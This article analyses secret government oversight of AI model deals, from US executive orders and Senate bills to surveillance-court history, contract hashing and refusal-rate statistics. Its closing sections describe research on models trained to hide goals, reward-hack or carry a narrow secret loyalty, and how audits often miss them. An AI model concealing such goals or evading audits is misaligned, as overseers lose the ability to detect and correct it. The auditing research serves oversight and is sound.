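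The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the period as ending with public release, but under the order it ends with the earlier release to partners. Access is subject to rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves their details to the framework.

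The order gives officials no power to block a model, and it states that the relevant section does not authorize a compulsory licence. But officials can apply pressure in other ways. Forlini reports that in June the government imposed export controls that effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. After that, a developer may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

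The order has no provision for collecting contracts. The government would learn of an adapted version if it met the cyber threshold and the developer chose to submit it, but the ministry's three terms are unrelated to cyber skills. The order does involve the government in one kind of deal, in which a developer gives a trusted partner early access. Officials help choose the partner, which makes them participants in the deal, so they would be poorly placed to judge it as outsiders afterwards. The National Security Agency is in a similar position because it belongs to the Pentagon, which buys these models.

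The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. More companies saw it at a meeting on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says the public, and much of the industry, still didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

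Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The first release came two weeks later and ran to 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the government had redacted nearly all of the substance. On 30 October four agencies refused to release any part of another 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

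The agencies relied on three exemptions for that document, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal papers such as drafts and legal advice. The first is a little surprising, because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication in August, a White House official answered that the administration need not broadcast things just because they are unclassified. Parts of the document may still be classified. The exemption for internal papers looks weaker, because officials have finished the framework and discussed it with the companies it applies to.

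### What happened to the public test reports

Until this summer, the public could read some of what the government learned from testing models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI also studies models with reduced or removed safeguards to find out what they can do.

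A tester who has both versions of a model can measure what a safeguard does, and a reviewer would need that comparison for Term A. But the agreements, as these reports describe them, cover new models before release. A developer that later sold a less restricted version to a ministry might not have to submit it for testing.

In June, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while it carried out the new order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress asked in August why the publications had stopped. By November the reports had not resumed, and the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. The White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its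 offices, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

Some work involving CAISSI is public. On 28 October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISSI. The answers could help with either legitimate research or a weapon. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A similar set of questions could show how far a customised model departs from the standard one. But Scale was publishing its own results, which don't replace the government's reports on particular models.

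### Is the secrecy justified?

The administration has a good argument for hiding the tests. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions they weren't trained on. Keeping the threshold classified is also easy to defend, since a developer that knew it could train a model to score just below it. Neither argument applies to the rest of the framework. The administration could publish which agencies take part, how they choose trusted partners and what the confidentiality rules are without revealing the tests or the threshold.

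A coalition of 28 groups from across the political spectrum accepts this distinction. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), concedes that some portions may have to stay confidential but asks for the release of the standards, structure and operational details. The groups also warn of capture, because if only the largest companies know the rules, those companies can prepare for and influence them while smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights have to guess. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worry that companies outside the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know too little about. The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, which would help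 those companies but not the public.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objects to "secret, voluntary rules". Outsiders could see which developers ignored public rules, and a court could enforce compulsory ones, but neither check works well when rules are secret and voluntary. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is an advocacy group in the middle of a lawsuit, but a federal judge in California reached the same conclusion about Anthropic.

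Defenders of CAISSI's move towards the White House told Associated Press that it might bring the unit more attention and money. The unit could use both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. The defenders and the critics could both be right, and without published reports outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a larger budget had improved the reviews.

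### Would anyone have to report the ministry's contract?

The table shows what regulators and buyers learn in confidence through each channel if the developer obeys the rules. The ministry is European in the first two rows and American in the others.

| Channel | Who receives the information | Must the parties report the contract? | What the recipient could learn about the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
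| EU register, closed section | The Commission and national authorities | No | Nothing from the entry; perhaps something from the technical documentation, for a high-risk use |
| EU model reports | The AI Office | No | Term A, if it weakens safeguards against a systemic risk; possibly Term B; probably not Term C |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | No | Nothing, unless the model is involved in a critical safety incident |
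| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No | The same as in California |
| Federal purchasing rules | The department that buys the model | It already has the contract | Nothing new, since it ordered all three |
| CAISSI's testing agreements | CAISSI | No | Term A, if the developer submits the ministry's version |
| Executive Order 14409 | The National Security Agency and other agencies | No | Probably nothing, since the tests measure cyber skills |

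## Can legislators, courts and ombudspersons act on what they learn in secret?

None of the American and European channels obliges a developer to hand over the ministry's contract. Two Senate bills from 2026 would give Congress more information about military AI, though not necessarily about contract terms. Legislators, judges and ombudspersons who received secrets in the past could often do little with them.

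### Two bills on military AI

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. It would require the Pentagon to add a reporting duty to its contracts for frontier models, including contracts it has already signed. Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights, foreign espionage or tampering within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have seven days to report security flaws and "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or evasion of safeguards.

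The reports would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who has publicly defended the exclusion of Anthropic, held that post in November. The defense secretary would pass the reports to other military offices and notify the Armed Services Committees of the Senate and House within seven days. The committees would therefore learn of tampering within about ten days of the developer discovering it, and of alarming behaviour within about two weeks.

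These duties cover accidents and attacks. The bill lists "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts and safety filters as an incident, so an alteration that the Pentagon ordered would presumably not count. A developer also would not have to report alarming behaviour that it had already disclosed to the Pentagon. If the invented ministry were the Pentagon, it would have ordered Terms A, B and C itself, and the developer would have nothing to report.

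Another part of S. 4656 comes closer to covering the contract. It defines some uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting and cyber operations. The Pentagon would have to notify the two committees at least 15 days before deploying such an application or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards. The notice would summarise the tests and describe the key safeguards and limitations. If analysts used the ministry's assistant to choose targets, an honest description would probably mention Term A, the lower refusal rate on weapons analysis. But the duty applies only to the first deployment of each category of application, so the Pentagon could lower the refusal rate a year later without sending a new notice.

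The bill gives Congress a veto over only one kind of system, autonomous weapons. It would ban most of them, and to get an exception, the Pentagon would have to send the committees a request with a classified annex explaining the military need, the limits on the weapon's use and the legal reasoning. The weapon could enter service only if Congress passed a resolution that named the system and its mission, and the approval would lapse after three years. Legislators would read the justification in secret and then vote in public. The bill does not require a similar vote on a contract that changes what a model refuses to do.

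Gillibrand introduced the second bill, S. 5601, in September with Jim Banks, a Republican. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill covers companies whose AI deals with the Pentagon are worth $100 million or more. These companies would tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, how the weights are protected, and when their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. The deadlines for reporting incidents match those in Gillibrand's earlier bill.

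Whether a deal qualifies would depend on how officials calculate its value. OpenAI's 2025 contract would qualify by its $200 million ceiling, but not by the $2 million that the Pentagon had committed. The bill, as Vincent describes it, would also send the information to the customer, so a legislator who wanted to know about a model's refusals would still have to ask the Pentagon.

It is unclear how much of either bill will survive in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee, and neither bill seems to have passed on its own. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a duty to report insider threats as something Banks worked on "in the NDAA". A weaker amendment, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June and apparently meant for the House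 version, would have had the Pentagon issue AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats.

### What an auditor with access found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can already examine military AI projects. On 14 October 2026, it published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

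GAO surveyed one official from each of the ten projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about these principles had permission to hire ten people, but only three of the posts were filled in February.

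These findings are useful, and outsiders could hardly have obtained them. But they come from officials' answers about their own projects, which are weaker evidence than tests of the systems would be. Some projects were also at an early stage, so an official who did not know about monitoring may not have planned it yet. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across more than 300.

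GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. It advised the Pentagon to clarify the responsibilities of its AI oversight office and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short a time to judge its response, but KJZZ reports that the Pentagon gave no date when asked. GAO's report said that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

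GAO has the advantage of being able to publish its findings. Legislators who had never heard of the division now know how many people work there, and they control the division's budget.

### The order on requests from Congress

Legislators can also question companies directly, but Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, makes it riskier for companies to answer. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), contractors must immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch, including requests that were already pending. They must then follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some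 information confidential. If a company disobeys, agencies must consider cancelling its contracts or barring it from future ones.

AI developers that sell to the government are contractors like any other. Suppose a committee asks OpenAI for the final version of P00003, the contract document in which The Intercept found the phrase "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI would have to alert the White House and the Pentagon at once. A signed contract is hard to describe as a confidential deliberation, so a claim of privilege over it would probably be weak. A claim over the emails between the two sides about the phrase is more likely, and the committee might need those emails to find out whether OpenAI really rejected it.

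The administration says the order protects candid communication. According to the passage quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, agencies that cannot rely on confidentiality will be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors". The order also accuses some congressional leaders of "harassing" companies. It argues that contractors may not know the government's legal position, which could lead to duplicate work and separate lawsuits.

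This argument has some merit. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to resist Congress, as CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* points out. The privilege would protect little if a committee could get an email from a contractor after an agency had lawfully withheld it. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) adds that consulting agencies before answering Congress matches earlier practice.

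But the order goes further than the legal opinion behind it. In August, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege can cover some communications with "private advisers", and commentators dispute even that. Mayer Brown notes that the order applies to all contractors, whether or not they advise the president or senior officials.

Lawyers have also found gaps in the text. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* observes that the order does not define a congressional request, so a question from a single member might be enough to require a notice. It also contains no detailed procedure for settling disagreements about privilege. MeriTalk collected objections from three law firms:

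- Snell & Wilmer warned that investigations could stall, because the White House has no deadline for deciding what to withhold.
- Crowell & Moring and Snell & Wilmer both questioned whether a company can safely rely on a claim of privilege made by an agency instead of the president.
- Arnold & Porter asked whether the order extends to requests from GAO.

If it does extend to GAO, an auditor who asked a developer about a model's refusals would alert the White House by asking.

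Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". Democratic Representative Jamie Raskin compared it to an "interoffice memo" with no force in federal law. Holland & Knight agrees more narrowly that the order changes no statute and that contractors must still obey a valid subpoena, which is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.

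A company may still obey an order it believes is unlawful. Tillipman (2026), *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, describes a choice between an "existential risk" to the business now and contempt proceedings later. Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work gives developers good reason to take the first risk seriously. The second may be remote, because the Justice Department, part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute people for contempt of Congress. A committee can go to court itself, but that takes time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

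A developer's employees could still approach Congress themselves. Two federal laws protect contractors' staff who tell members of Congress about serious misconduct, such as gross mismanagement of a contract, and the order does not change these laws. But National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* explains that they do not apply to the intelligence agencies. An engineer working on a model for the National Security Agency (NSA) would need to find protection elsewhere. The laws also protect only the employee, so the company could lose its contract for answering a committee's questions.

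By the start of December, the Office of Management and Budget had apparently not issued the guidance the order calls for, and no court seems to have ruled on the order. Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the first disputes will probably come soon after.

### The senator who could not ask his staff

A legislator who gets secret information may still be unable to use it. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept, without warrants, some communications between people in the United States and people abroad. The White House told only a few members of Congress, mainly the senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's intelligence committee.

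Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms. The surveillance continued, and the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in December 2005. Rockefeller released his letter a few days later.

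Rockefeller lacked expert help. A legislator would face a similar problem if told that a ministry's model now refuses 10% of weapons questions instead of 30%. Without a specialist to examine the questions and answers, the legislator couldn't tell whether the change made the model more useful or more dangerous.

The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, thought Rockefeller had exaggerated his helplessness, since a senator has many ways to put pressure on the executive. Roberts was partly right, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But to do the same, Rockefeller would have had to reveal a secret programme that he admitted he did not understand. For quieter methods, such as cutting the programme's budget, he would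 have needed the votes of colleagues he was not allowed to tell about it.

Expert staff would have solved only part of the problem. Senator Ron Wyden, another member of the same committee, understood that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn of it, but he could not tell them what it was. They found out two years later, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents on the mass collection of telephone records.

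Government lawyers achieved more than the legislators who had been briefed. In March 2004 the Justice Department concluded that part of the NSA programme lacked a legal basis and refused to certify it. Bush renewed the programme anyway, but changed it after the deputy attorney general and the FBI director prepared to resign. They understood the law, and their resignations would have been public even if their reasons stayed secret.

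The briefings also helped the administration defend the programme. When it became public, Bush said that leaders in Congress had been briefed more than a dozen times. A ministry could cite a confidential review of its AI contract in the same way.

### The court that heard one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide, in secret, whether the government may carry out surveillance inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. Its eleven members are federal judges with life tenure, whom the Chief Justice assigns to the court for up to seven years. They have legal staff, access to classified information and the power to refuse an application, so their formal position is much stronger than Rockefeller's was.

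The court rejects few applications, but the government can revise or withdraw an application when the judges object. The approval rate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the court is a rubber stamp, as critics often call it. In 2013 the court's presiding judge reported that about a quarter of the applications in a three-month period had changed substantially during review.

The more serious weakness is that the judges normally hear only the government's account of the facts, and the target does not know about the case and so cannot correct it. FBI agents must therefore keep a file that supports each factual claim in an application. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, the FBI had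 not told the court that Page had previously been an approved contact of another US agency and had given it information about Russian intelligence officers. That history might have made his Russian contacts look less suspicious. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email about Page's relationship with that agency, and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so.

The problem extended beyond one politically charged case. In March 2020 the inspector general reported on a sample of 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them. He found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application. The sample shows that the judges had been relying on a checking procedure that often did not work. It does not show that most of the surveillance was unjustified, because the Justice Department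 later told the court that it considered only a few of these errors material.

The court had binding powers and judges with secure tenure, but it usually heard only from the government. In an ordinary trial, Page's lawyer would have had every reason to mention Page's work with the other agency. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government or explain technical matters, but mainly in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, which a routine application containing a false statement may not do.

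A tribunal for AI deals could make the same mistake. If only the ministry and the developer appeared before it, both would describe the contract in a way meant to win approval. A judge could order them to remove Term C, the secret preference for the ministry, but someone would first have to tell the judge that a side letter existed.

Unlike the court, the inspector general could not order the FBI to do anything, but he could read its files and publish what he found. Eight days after his 2019 report, the court publicly criticised the FBI and ordered it to explain how it would make its applications more accurate, then appointed an outside lawyer to assess the FBI's answer. Together, the two bodies achieved what neither had managed alone, but only after the surveillance of Page had ended.

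### The ombudsperson who could not give orders

European courts have had to decide whether a reviewer working in secret in another country protects people well enough. Under EU law, companies may send personal data freely to countries whose protections the European Commission considers adequate. In 2016 the Commission approved Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending data to the United States. Because Europeans worried about American surveillance, the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to handle their complaints.

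A European who suspected surveillance could complain through a national authority. The ombudsperson would examine the complaint with intelligence officials and inspectors general. The complainant then received a standard answer confirming that the agencies had complied with the law or had corrected any violation. The answer never revealed whether there had been any surveillance.

The EU Court of Justice rejected Privacy Shield in July 2020, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. The Court objected that the ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state and had no particular protection against dismissal, and that nothing indicated the ombudsperson could make decisions that bound the intelligence agencies. It also objected to the scope of American surveillance itself, so a better ombudsperson might not have saved Privacy Shield.

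The office was not condemned for its standard answer. An ombudsperson can keep the facts secret and still protect people if the office is independent and the agencies have to obey it. Otherwise, a complainant has no reason to trust an answer that a problem was "corrected".

President Joe Biden replaced the arrangement in October 2022. Complaints now go first to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and can then go to the Data Protection Review Court. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government for renewable four-year terms and can dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. Three judges hear each case, and their decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

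The new court also has a special advocate with a security clearance, who sees the classified file and argues for the complainant's interests. But the advocate is not the complainant's lawyer and cannot discuss the secret evidence with them. At the end, the court tells the complainant only that it either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, which is almost as uninformative as the old answer.

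Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the new system. He argued, among other things, that the review court was not independent because it depended on the executive. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It relied on the limits on removing the review court's judges and on rules that bar the attorney general and the intelligence agencies from improperly influencing them.

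The General Court considered the system only as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission approved it. In January 2025, before the judgment, the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps to supervise the complaints system. The review court's judges are better protected than the ombudsperson was, but the court itself is no better protected, because it rests on an executive order and a regulation that a president and an attorney general can rewrite without Congress. In October 2025 Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had rejected the previous system.

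### The powers a reviewer needs

The table compares the powers of the reviewers in these cases.

| Reviewer | Expert help | Opposing voice | Binding orders | Secure tenure | Way to reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators briefed in 2003 | None allowed | None | None for a member acting alone | Until the next election | A speech in Congress, at great political risk |
| Surveillance court | Legal staff | Rare | Yes | Life tenure as federal judges | Some opinions, after declassification |
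| Justice Department's inspector general | Own investigators | The agency can comment | No | Weak, since the president can remove him | Reports, partly redacted |
| Government Accountability Office | Own auditors | The agency can comment | No | A 15-year term for its head | Reports |
| Privacy Shield ombudsperson | Other officials | None | No | No particular protection | A standard answer to the complainant |
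| Data Protection Review Court | Experienced judges | Special advocate | Yes | Renewable four-year terms | A standard answer to the complainant |

Binding orders and publicity can partly replace each other. The inspector general and GAO can't give orders, but agencies have to answer their reports in front of Congress and the press. The Data Protection Review Court says almost nothing in public, but agencies must obey it. The legislators of 2003 and the ombudsperson had, for practical purposes, neither binding power nor publicity, and theirs are the weakest cases in the table. A reviewer of AI deals who must stay silent should therefore be able to block or change a term, and one who can only give advice should at least be allowed to announce that the ministry rejected it.

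Expert help and someone to argue the other side are harder to replace, because even a powerful reviewer can decide badly on bad information. For Term A, the reviewer mainly needs specialists who can run the 1,000 test requests. Term B, which makes the model avoid discussing a border dispute, is easy to confirm but politically contentious. The ministry and the developer both want it, so the reviewer should hear from someone who represents the people who will read the model's answers.

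Tenure matters most for Term C. A reviewer who tells a powerful ministry to give up a secret advantage may anger the government that decides the reviewer's next appointment. Four years of protection from dismissal would help, but a reviewer who hopes to be reappointed might still hesitate.

Congress as a whole has most of these powers, including control of the money, but a few briefed members do not. S. 4656 would at least send its notices to two full committees, whose cleared staff could presumably read them. Those committees could call experts, hear from critics in closed session and refuse to fund a system. But they would need to know the terms of the invented contract before using any of these powers on it, and the bill does not require anyone to disclose those terms to them.

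## How can a reviewer check that the contract is complete and the model follows it?

Suppose the invented ministry hands a contract to a reviewer who has the powers that the briefed legislators and the Privacy Shield ombudsperson lacked. The reviewer still has to check that the parties signed this contract, that it is the whole agreement, and that the model in use follows it. Cryptography can almost settle which text the parties agreed on, and statistics can settle much about whether the model follows it, but no technique can prove that the contract is complete.

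### Is this the signed contract?

The government lawyer who confirmed and then disowned a version of P00003 apparently had no quick way to tell which version was final. A cryptographic commitment would provide one by letting the parties publicly lock in a text without revealing it.

The method relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. For the ministry's contract, a commitment would work as follows:

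1. The ministry and the developer put the final text and its annexes into one file.
2. They generate a long random number and join the text to it.
3. They run the result through the hash function and publish the string on the day they sign, for instance in an official gazette.
4. They give the reviewer the file and the random number in confidence.
5. The reviewer joins the two, runs the same function and compares the result with the published string.
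6. If the ministry releases the contract years later, it also releases the number, and anybody can repeat the comparison.

In symbols, the parties publish h = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function, r is the random number, m is the contract, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew the whole contract except the refusal rate in Term A could hash a hundred versions, one for each whole percentage, and see which hash matched h.

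If the strings match, the parties had committed to exactly this text by the date of publication, so they can't show one version to the reviewer and another to voters. A published string could also have shown which version of P00003 the Pentagon and OpenAI had committed to, but only to someone with the complete text and the random number, because a redacted file gives a different string.

The parties can solve the redaction problem by committing to each clause separately, with a new random number for each. With this method, OpenAI could have proved that the clauses it published came from the committed text while keeping the others secret.

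A match does not prove that anybody signed the text, because the parties could publish the string of a draft. If both sides also sign the string digitally, neither can easily claim later that the text was only a draft. To cover amendments, the contract could provide that no change takes effect until the parties publish a new string. The public could then also see how often they had changed the deal.

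### Is it the whole agreement?

Term C, under which the model favours the ministry in rare situations, is in a side letter. If the parties leave that letter out of the file, the strings still match and the reviewer sees nothing wrong, because a commitment fixes only the text inside the file. The commitment also does not prove that the parties carried out any of the terms.

The committed contract could include a clause stating that no other agreement binds the parties. This would make the side letter hard to enforce in court, so it would be less attractive to a developer that expected payment for Term C and did not trust the ministry. But two parties that hope to do business for years may honor the side letter without needing a court to enforce it.

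The reviewer can also ask a named official and a named executive to certify that no other agreement affects the model's behaviour, with penalties for a false statement. Someone who has signed a secret agreement may also be willing to sign a false certificate. But a careful executive will ask colleagues before signing, and one of them may know about the secret agreement.

Looking for traces of the work may be more productive. To carry out Term C, somebody had to write training examples or edit the system prompt, and presumably test the result. IAPS recommends tamper-proof logs and auditable records of which data developers use in training and where it came from. It is mainly concerned with hostile states, rogue employees and other attackers, but a reviewer could use the same records to match every training run on the ministry's version to a clause in the contract. The reviewer would have reason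 to ask about any run that no clause explains. A single line in a system prompt, agreed over the phone, leaves far fewer traces, so the reviewer also needs to read the prompt.

### Counting refusals

Term A, the cut in refusals on weapons analysis from 30% to 10%, is easy to test by comparison. The reviewer sends weapons questions to the standard model and to the ministry's version, through test accounts like those that Chinese officials use, and counts the refusals. The number of requests each model must receive is approximately

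n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that if the models really refuse equally often, the test will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The figure 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the reviewer has four chances in five of detecting a difference of the expected size.

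For a fall from 30% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.09) ÷ 0.04, or about 59 requests per model. For a fall from 30% to 25%, it gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250. The second fall is a quarter the size of the first but takes about 21 times as many requests to detect, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

With 59 requests, the reviewer can tell that refusals have fallen but not that they have fallen to 10%. If the ministry's version refuses 6 of the 59, its true refusal rate could plausibly be between 5% and 20%. If it refuses 100 of 1,000, the range shrinks to 8–12%, which is narrow enough to check the figure in the contract.

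The reviewer should write new requests instead of relying only on the 1,000 the parties agreed on. The developer knows those and may have trained the model on them, so the model could refuse 10% of the agreed requests and 2% of similar ones.

The refusal percentage can also be correct even when the change is bad. The ministry's version answers at least 200 of the agreed requests that the standard model refuses. The refusal rate would be the same whether these were all arms-control questions or included requests for instructions for making nerve gas, so someone with the right expertise has to read them.

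A reviewer can check Term B, which makes the model avoid a border dispute, without elaborate statistics by asking both versions a few dozen questions about that border and others. If only the ministry's version avoids the questions, and only those about that border, there is little doubt that it follows the term.

### Searching for a rare behaviour

Term C is much harder to find by sampling. If a behaviour shows on a proportion q of requests, the probability of seeing it at least once in n random requests is

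P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose Term C visibly changes the assistant's response to 1 request in 10,000. A reviewer who sends 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the change at least once. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs to send about 30,000 requests (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999)). But if 5,000 officials each send the assistant twenty requests a day, the change will appear about ten times a day.

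Even 30,000 requests may not be enough, because the calculation holds only if the test requests resemble the ministry's real ones. If Term C shows only when someone drafts a complaint against the ministry, and the reviewer's requests include no complaints, the reviewer will not find it however many requests they send. The reviewer also has to recognise the behaviour, which is hard to do from a single answer because one that presents the ministry kindly looks like any other polite answer.

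A reviewer who knows where to look needs far fewer requests. If Term C affects one complaint in ten, a reviewer who tests only complaints needs 29 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. Researchers have therefore studied how well auditors can discover a hidden behaviour without being told what it is.

### The blind audit of 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of "reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Dillingham and colleagues add that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only query the model, and Dillingham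 and colleagues point out that most outside auditors have no better access than that.

One team's failure is weak evidence that querying doesn't work. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the successful teams had both.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal calculations. It found the goal in 13% of attempts. When it failed, it had often fixed on an early guess and stopped looking elsewhere. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to success.

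A related agent had an easier task because researchers told it which behaviour to look for. It had to build a test that separated models with the behaviour from models without it, and it succeeded in 88% of runs. This result is encouraging for checking terms that a contract discloses, such as Terms A and B, but it is little evidence that an agent could find Term C.

### How much does access to the model's internals help?

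Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of tests with 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. One of the behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to Term C. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A reviewer could use this method only if the developer gave them more flexible access to the model than a normal chat window.

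Tools that inspect the model's internals were less effective. They helped on some models, but on average did worse than ordinary chat on models given the stronger training against admitting their behaviour. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received that stronger training. For these models, the agent identified only 22.2% of the behaviours on average across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

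This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 audit, because none of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues tested could search the training data. Access to the data may have mattered more in the earlier experiment than access to the weights. The agents also sometimes received useful evidence but failed to turn it into the right guess, so a skilled human might have got more out of the same access.

### Models with a secret loyalty

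Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something even closer to Term C. They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances, by encouraging users who already held extreme views to act on those views. Otherwise the models behaved normally. They then audited the models only by querying them, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance.

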